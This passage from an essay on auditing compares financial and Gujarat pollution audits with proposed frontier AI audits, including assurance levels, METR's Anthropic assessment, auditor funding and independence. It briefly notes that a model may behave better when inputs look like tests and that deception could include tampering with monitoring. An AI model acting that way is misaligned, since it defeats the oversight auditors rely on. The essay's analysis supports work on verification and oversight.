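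The board has also proposed dropping some of the quality-control rules it adopted in 2024, including a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality-control systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). But enforcement continues. Prickett (2026) reported in November that the board had created five specialist units to investigate misconduct (*PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

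The client-payment arrangement from the 1930s has survived every scandal, while legislators and officials are still arguing over the safeguards Congress added seventy years later. If AI auditing keeps client payment and relies on a strong overseer, that overseer could be weakened too.

### False readings in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has had private pollution audits since 1996, when its High Court ordered them because government inspections seemed to be failing. Factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a certified audit firm. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in the factory's air and water, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution board.

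The court's safeguards include letting the board strike off an auditor who files false reports and barring firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Three former SEC chairmen had asked Congress to require similar rotation in 2002, without success. Rotation was not enough to keep audits honest in Gujarat, where plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit. An honest audit cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

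Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a replacement with the pollution board's help. They took the 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half to have new audit terms in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
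- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

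Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that were still under the old terms. Those auditors did not know that anyone would check their work. The table shows the approximate share of readings that were within the legal limits:

| | According to the auditor | According to the re-check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old terms | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
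| New terms | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

False reports of compliance thus fell by about 80%. Auditors under the old terms reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles from boilers, but re-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would look believable and attract little attention.

Factories under the new terms also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The average effect was modest, but the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Accurate reports put them at the greatest risk, because the pollution board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the water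 or electricity of about one plant in ten. Similarly accurate audits would probably have much less effect under New York City's hiring law, which lets an employer keep using software with a very low impact ratio.

In 2015 the pollution board began assigning auditors at random across the state. The original arrangement had lasted nineteen years, and it ended after officials had seen an alternative tested in local factories.

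### Which parts of the reform did the work

In this experiment, random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and re-checks all began together at the same plants, so the researchers could not measure the effect of any one of them. Central payment alone might have achieved little, so the experiment does not show that auditors are honest when someone other than the client pays them.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants with new terms. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that the accuracy bonus helped beyond the other changes. That evidence is weaker, because the bonus started for everyone in the second year and they had no randomly chosen group without it.

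They give good reasons to think the parts depend on one another. If a central pool pays more but nobody re-checks the readings, a factory can bribe the auditor and both are better off. With re-checks but no random assignment, an auditor still gains business from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would also fail if the fee were lower than the cost of taking the samples. A regulator who copied only the cheapest part could get none of the benefit.

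Gujarat's auditors also had an easier task than AI auditors do. The law set a number for each pollutant, and the colleges used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors, so a large difference between their readings was strong evidence of a false report. But two honest teams could test a model for deception in different ways and reach different answers. Re-checks should work best for AI claims that another team can repeat exactly, such as a score on a fixed set of questions. Plants in Gujarat also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls for the day, much as a model may behave better when its input looks like a test.

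### Four levels of assurance for AI

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a system for auditing AI, drawing on company accounts and several other fields. Many of them work for organisations that would do the audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the market they describe. They mainly propose that auditors state how much confidence readers can place in their conclusions, using one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A high level can accompany a bad result, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

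| Level | Scope | Access | Duration | What a dishonest company could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system | Use through an API, the model's written reasoning and some internal information | Weeks to a few months | Almost anything, as the auditor mostly accepts what the company states |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | Part of the model's internals, unredacted safety documents, records of decisions and computing use, and staff interviews | Months at least | Long-running concealment, or problems in areas the auditor did not sample |
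| AAL-3, high | All the company's activities | White-box access to every model, training data, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Several years | Only sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, including its hardware | Records that reveal tampering, checks on chips and surprise inspections by several teams | Continuous | Very little, apart from evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

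Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models. They suggest AAL-4 audits might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

AAL-1 is a low standard. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other fields would not call work at this level an audit. They count METR's review of a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits, although METR avoids the word "audit".

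### Why the top two levels are out of reach

An auditor at AAL-3 or AAL-4 has to show that nothing important is missing from the evidence, which is much harder than checking the evidence the company supplies. Someone can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The sampling check in the July incident showed that OpenAI's transcripts covered most of one message board's activity, but an AAL-3 auditor would need similar confidence about the whole company.

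One proposed method is compute accounting. Suppose a company's chips could do 100 units of work in a month and its records account for 97 of them. The auditor can then infer that any secret training run used at most 3 units, if the auditor knows about all the chips and nobody has falsified the records. Companies and auditors cannot yet reliably guarantee either condition at the scale of a whole company.

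The auditor also has to keep checking, since a change the next day could make the conclusion wrong. The information that would convince an outsider is often what a competitor or a spy would most like to have. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, could solve this secrecy problem, but they still need too much computing power for frontier models. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a related technique, in which both sides keep their secrets during a test, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

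Brundage and colleagues also suggest simpler measures, such as rewarding employees who report hidden computing power. They guess that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if companies and governments soon invest heavily, but they call both dates uncertain.

### METR's work at Anthropic on this scale

They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of 2026. That November, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. The assessment is a fair test of the forecast because METR had more access there than any other evaluator.

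METR's assessment meets several of the requirements for AAL-2, through its length, staff interviews and access to confidential documents, but falls short of others. METR examined one question about research speed, whereas an AAL-2 auditor would look at the company's safety practices more broadly. METR also relied largely on scores and records that Anthropic had produced. AAL-2 requires auditors to repeat a sample of the company's tests themselves and to confirm that the models they examined are the ones in use.

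AAL-2 also requires stricter independence, including a waiting period before people move between the auditor and the company. A member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during the work. On balance, the assessment falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2, closer to AAL-2 in time and access but to AAL-1 in scope. If Anthropic had hidden records from METR, an audit at either level could easily have missed it.

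The levels describe the auditor's confidence, which readers can't fully share when the company has redacted most of the key evidence, as Anthropic did here.

### Paying auditors and auditing them

AAL-3 would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers or an industry levy. They don't choose among these because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. Insurers have the clearest interest in accuracy, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But some have begun excluding AI harms from their policies, and an insurer that doesn't cover a risk has no reason to pay anyone to measure it.

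Paying auditors before they report is not enough to make them independent, because they may still hope for the next contract. pymetrics paid its auditors this way, which protected that one audit. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence when it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would struggle to stay below those limits, since even with five clients of equal size, each would provide 20% of its fees.

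METR takes no fees from the companies it evaluates, so who pays it matters less than who invites it. Even if auditors were paid from a central pool, Anthropic could still decide whether to invite METR back. Random assignment addressed this problem in Gujarat because plants could not dismiss auditors they disliked. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to make it harder for companies to seek out lenient auditors, but they don't propose assigning auditors at random.

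Consulting raises the Enron problem more directly. Accenture, Anthropic's partner in embedded evaluation, also earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between auditing and consulting, and they want the lead auditor to hold no shares in the company being audited. They would allow other team members to hold shares they disclose, because many people with the right skills own some.

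Under the proposal, a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB would supervise the auditors. Governments would approve its standards, and it could fine auditors or take away their accreditation. Several governments might appoint and remove its board members so that no single country controlled it. People from outside both AI and auditing would hold a significant share of the seats. The body could also give a second auditor the same access as the first and compare their conclusions. This resembles the re-checks in Gujarat and may be the most useful part of the plan, because it tests whether an audit was right, not just whether the paperwork was complete.

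Accreditation would begin with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, followed by specialist qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do technical work under an accredited lead. Brundage and colleagues hope to train academics, including graduate students, because many people at universities have the right technical skills. The growth of product safety testing laboratories shows that strong demand can eventually produce enough qualified firms, though those laboratories had decades to develop.

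### Protecting auditors from lawsuits

An AI auditor may have a few dozen staff and a client worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The client could sue if the auditor reports a fault and the share price falls, and so could people hurt by a fault the auditor missed. A careful auditor might therefore refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, even though they most need an audit.

Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a legal rule that would protect auditors from liability if they test in good faith, follow agreed rules, and report faults responsibly without misusing confidential information. It would also stop companies from suspending researchers' accounts for legitimate testing. Companies could already promise much of this in their own terms, as many software makers do for people who report security flaws.

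The safe harbour might also protect careless auditors. If it covered the auditor and the developer could use a clean audit as its defence, an injured person might have nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues want any protection to avoid this gap. They are also wary of proposals to shield developers in exchange for being audited, since a company could then gain legal protection through a shallow audit.

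### What AI auditors lack

The literature review in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites several surveys of the field that found auditors lack shared standards, tools and legal protection. Brundage and colleagues list more mundane complaints from testers of frontier models: limits on the number of queries, faults in a company's API that appear only after hours of testing, and models that the company updates halfway through. A busy company sometimes substitutes a weaker version of a model without telling anyone, which can ruin a test before the tester notices.

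Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, argue that more access and resources will not be enough for evaluators if somebody else controls them. Their framework covers who decides what to test, who controls the computers, data, money and models needed for the test, on what terms the evaluator can use them, and whether they are good enough for the purpose. It also covers whether the evaluator could choose a target, publish the results and repeat the test later without anyone's approval.

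They applied it to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Projects whose evaluators designed the work but did not control these resources were at most partly independent. To see whether regional poverty alone explained this, they also examined three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led a 2025 test of AI agents, for which Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and checked data in Kiswahili, but there is no record of Kenya's institute running a model.

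Twelve projects are a small sample, and two of them did not involve running models. The lack of a record also doesn't prove that Kenya could not have run the tests. But the distinction also applies well outside Africa. Under the framework, a charitable grant counts as the evaluator's own resource because nobody can withdraw it at will during the funded period, while free use of a company's models counts only in part. METR has plenty of charitable money and writes its own tests, but it depended on OpenAI's models to read the transcripts from the July incident. By this measure, even the best-funded private evaluators are only partly independent.

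Requiring accreditation to lead an audit could widen the gap, because it would favour organisations that already have computing power and contacts at the companies, nearly all of which are in the United States or the United Kingdom.

### Cost, experts, capture and box-ticking

Cost is a weak objection to these audits for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Enron's yearly audit cost about 25 times the lowest AAL-2 estimate, even before adjusting for inflation. But a small company might cancel a product because it can't afford the audit, which is a reason to base the requirement on how capable the model is.

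The shortage of experts is more serious. As of January 2026, only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety tests of frontier AI. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff, and METR had between 21 and 50. Brundage and colleagues think the field could recruit enough people from universities and larger firms to audit all frontier developers at the lower assurance levels, but not at the higher ones. A law that required AAL-3 audits now would mostly produce bad audits labelled AAL-3. In New York City, a legal requirement for audits quickly created a market for superficial work.

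An overseer can also become too close to those it supervises. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from managers. The regulator had relied on Boeing partly because it could not match the company's expertise or salaries. A body that supervised AI auditors would have the same difficulty, and would probably have to recruit from the auditors and developers it supervised. Outsiders on its board would help only if they could understand the technical disputes.

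Box-ticking is the hardest problem to prevent, because the usual remedies for bias and inconsistency make it worse. Standard forms let readers compare companies and make it harder for an auditor to do a client favours, but they also let the client prepare for what the auditor will check. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping an audit's goals fixed while letting its methods change, with auditors free to follow up anything suspicious. That freedom also makes it easier for an auditor to be lenient. The PCAOB has inspected audit firms for more than twenty years, under a law Congress passed in response to Enron, and its inspectors still find auditors who complete the procedures but miss the problem.
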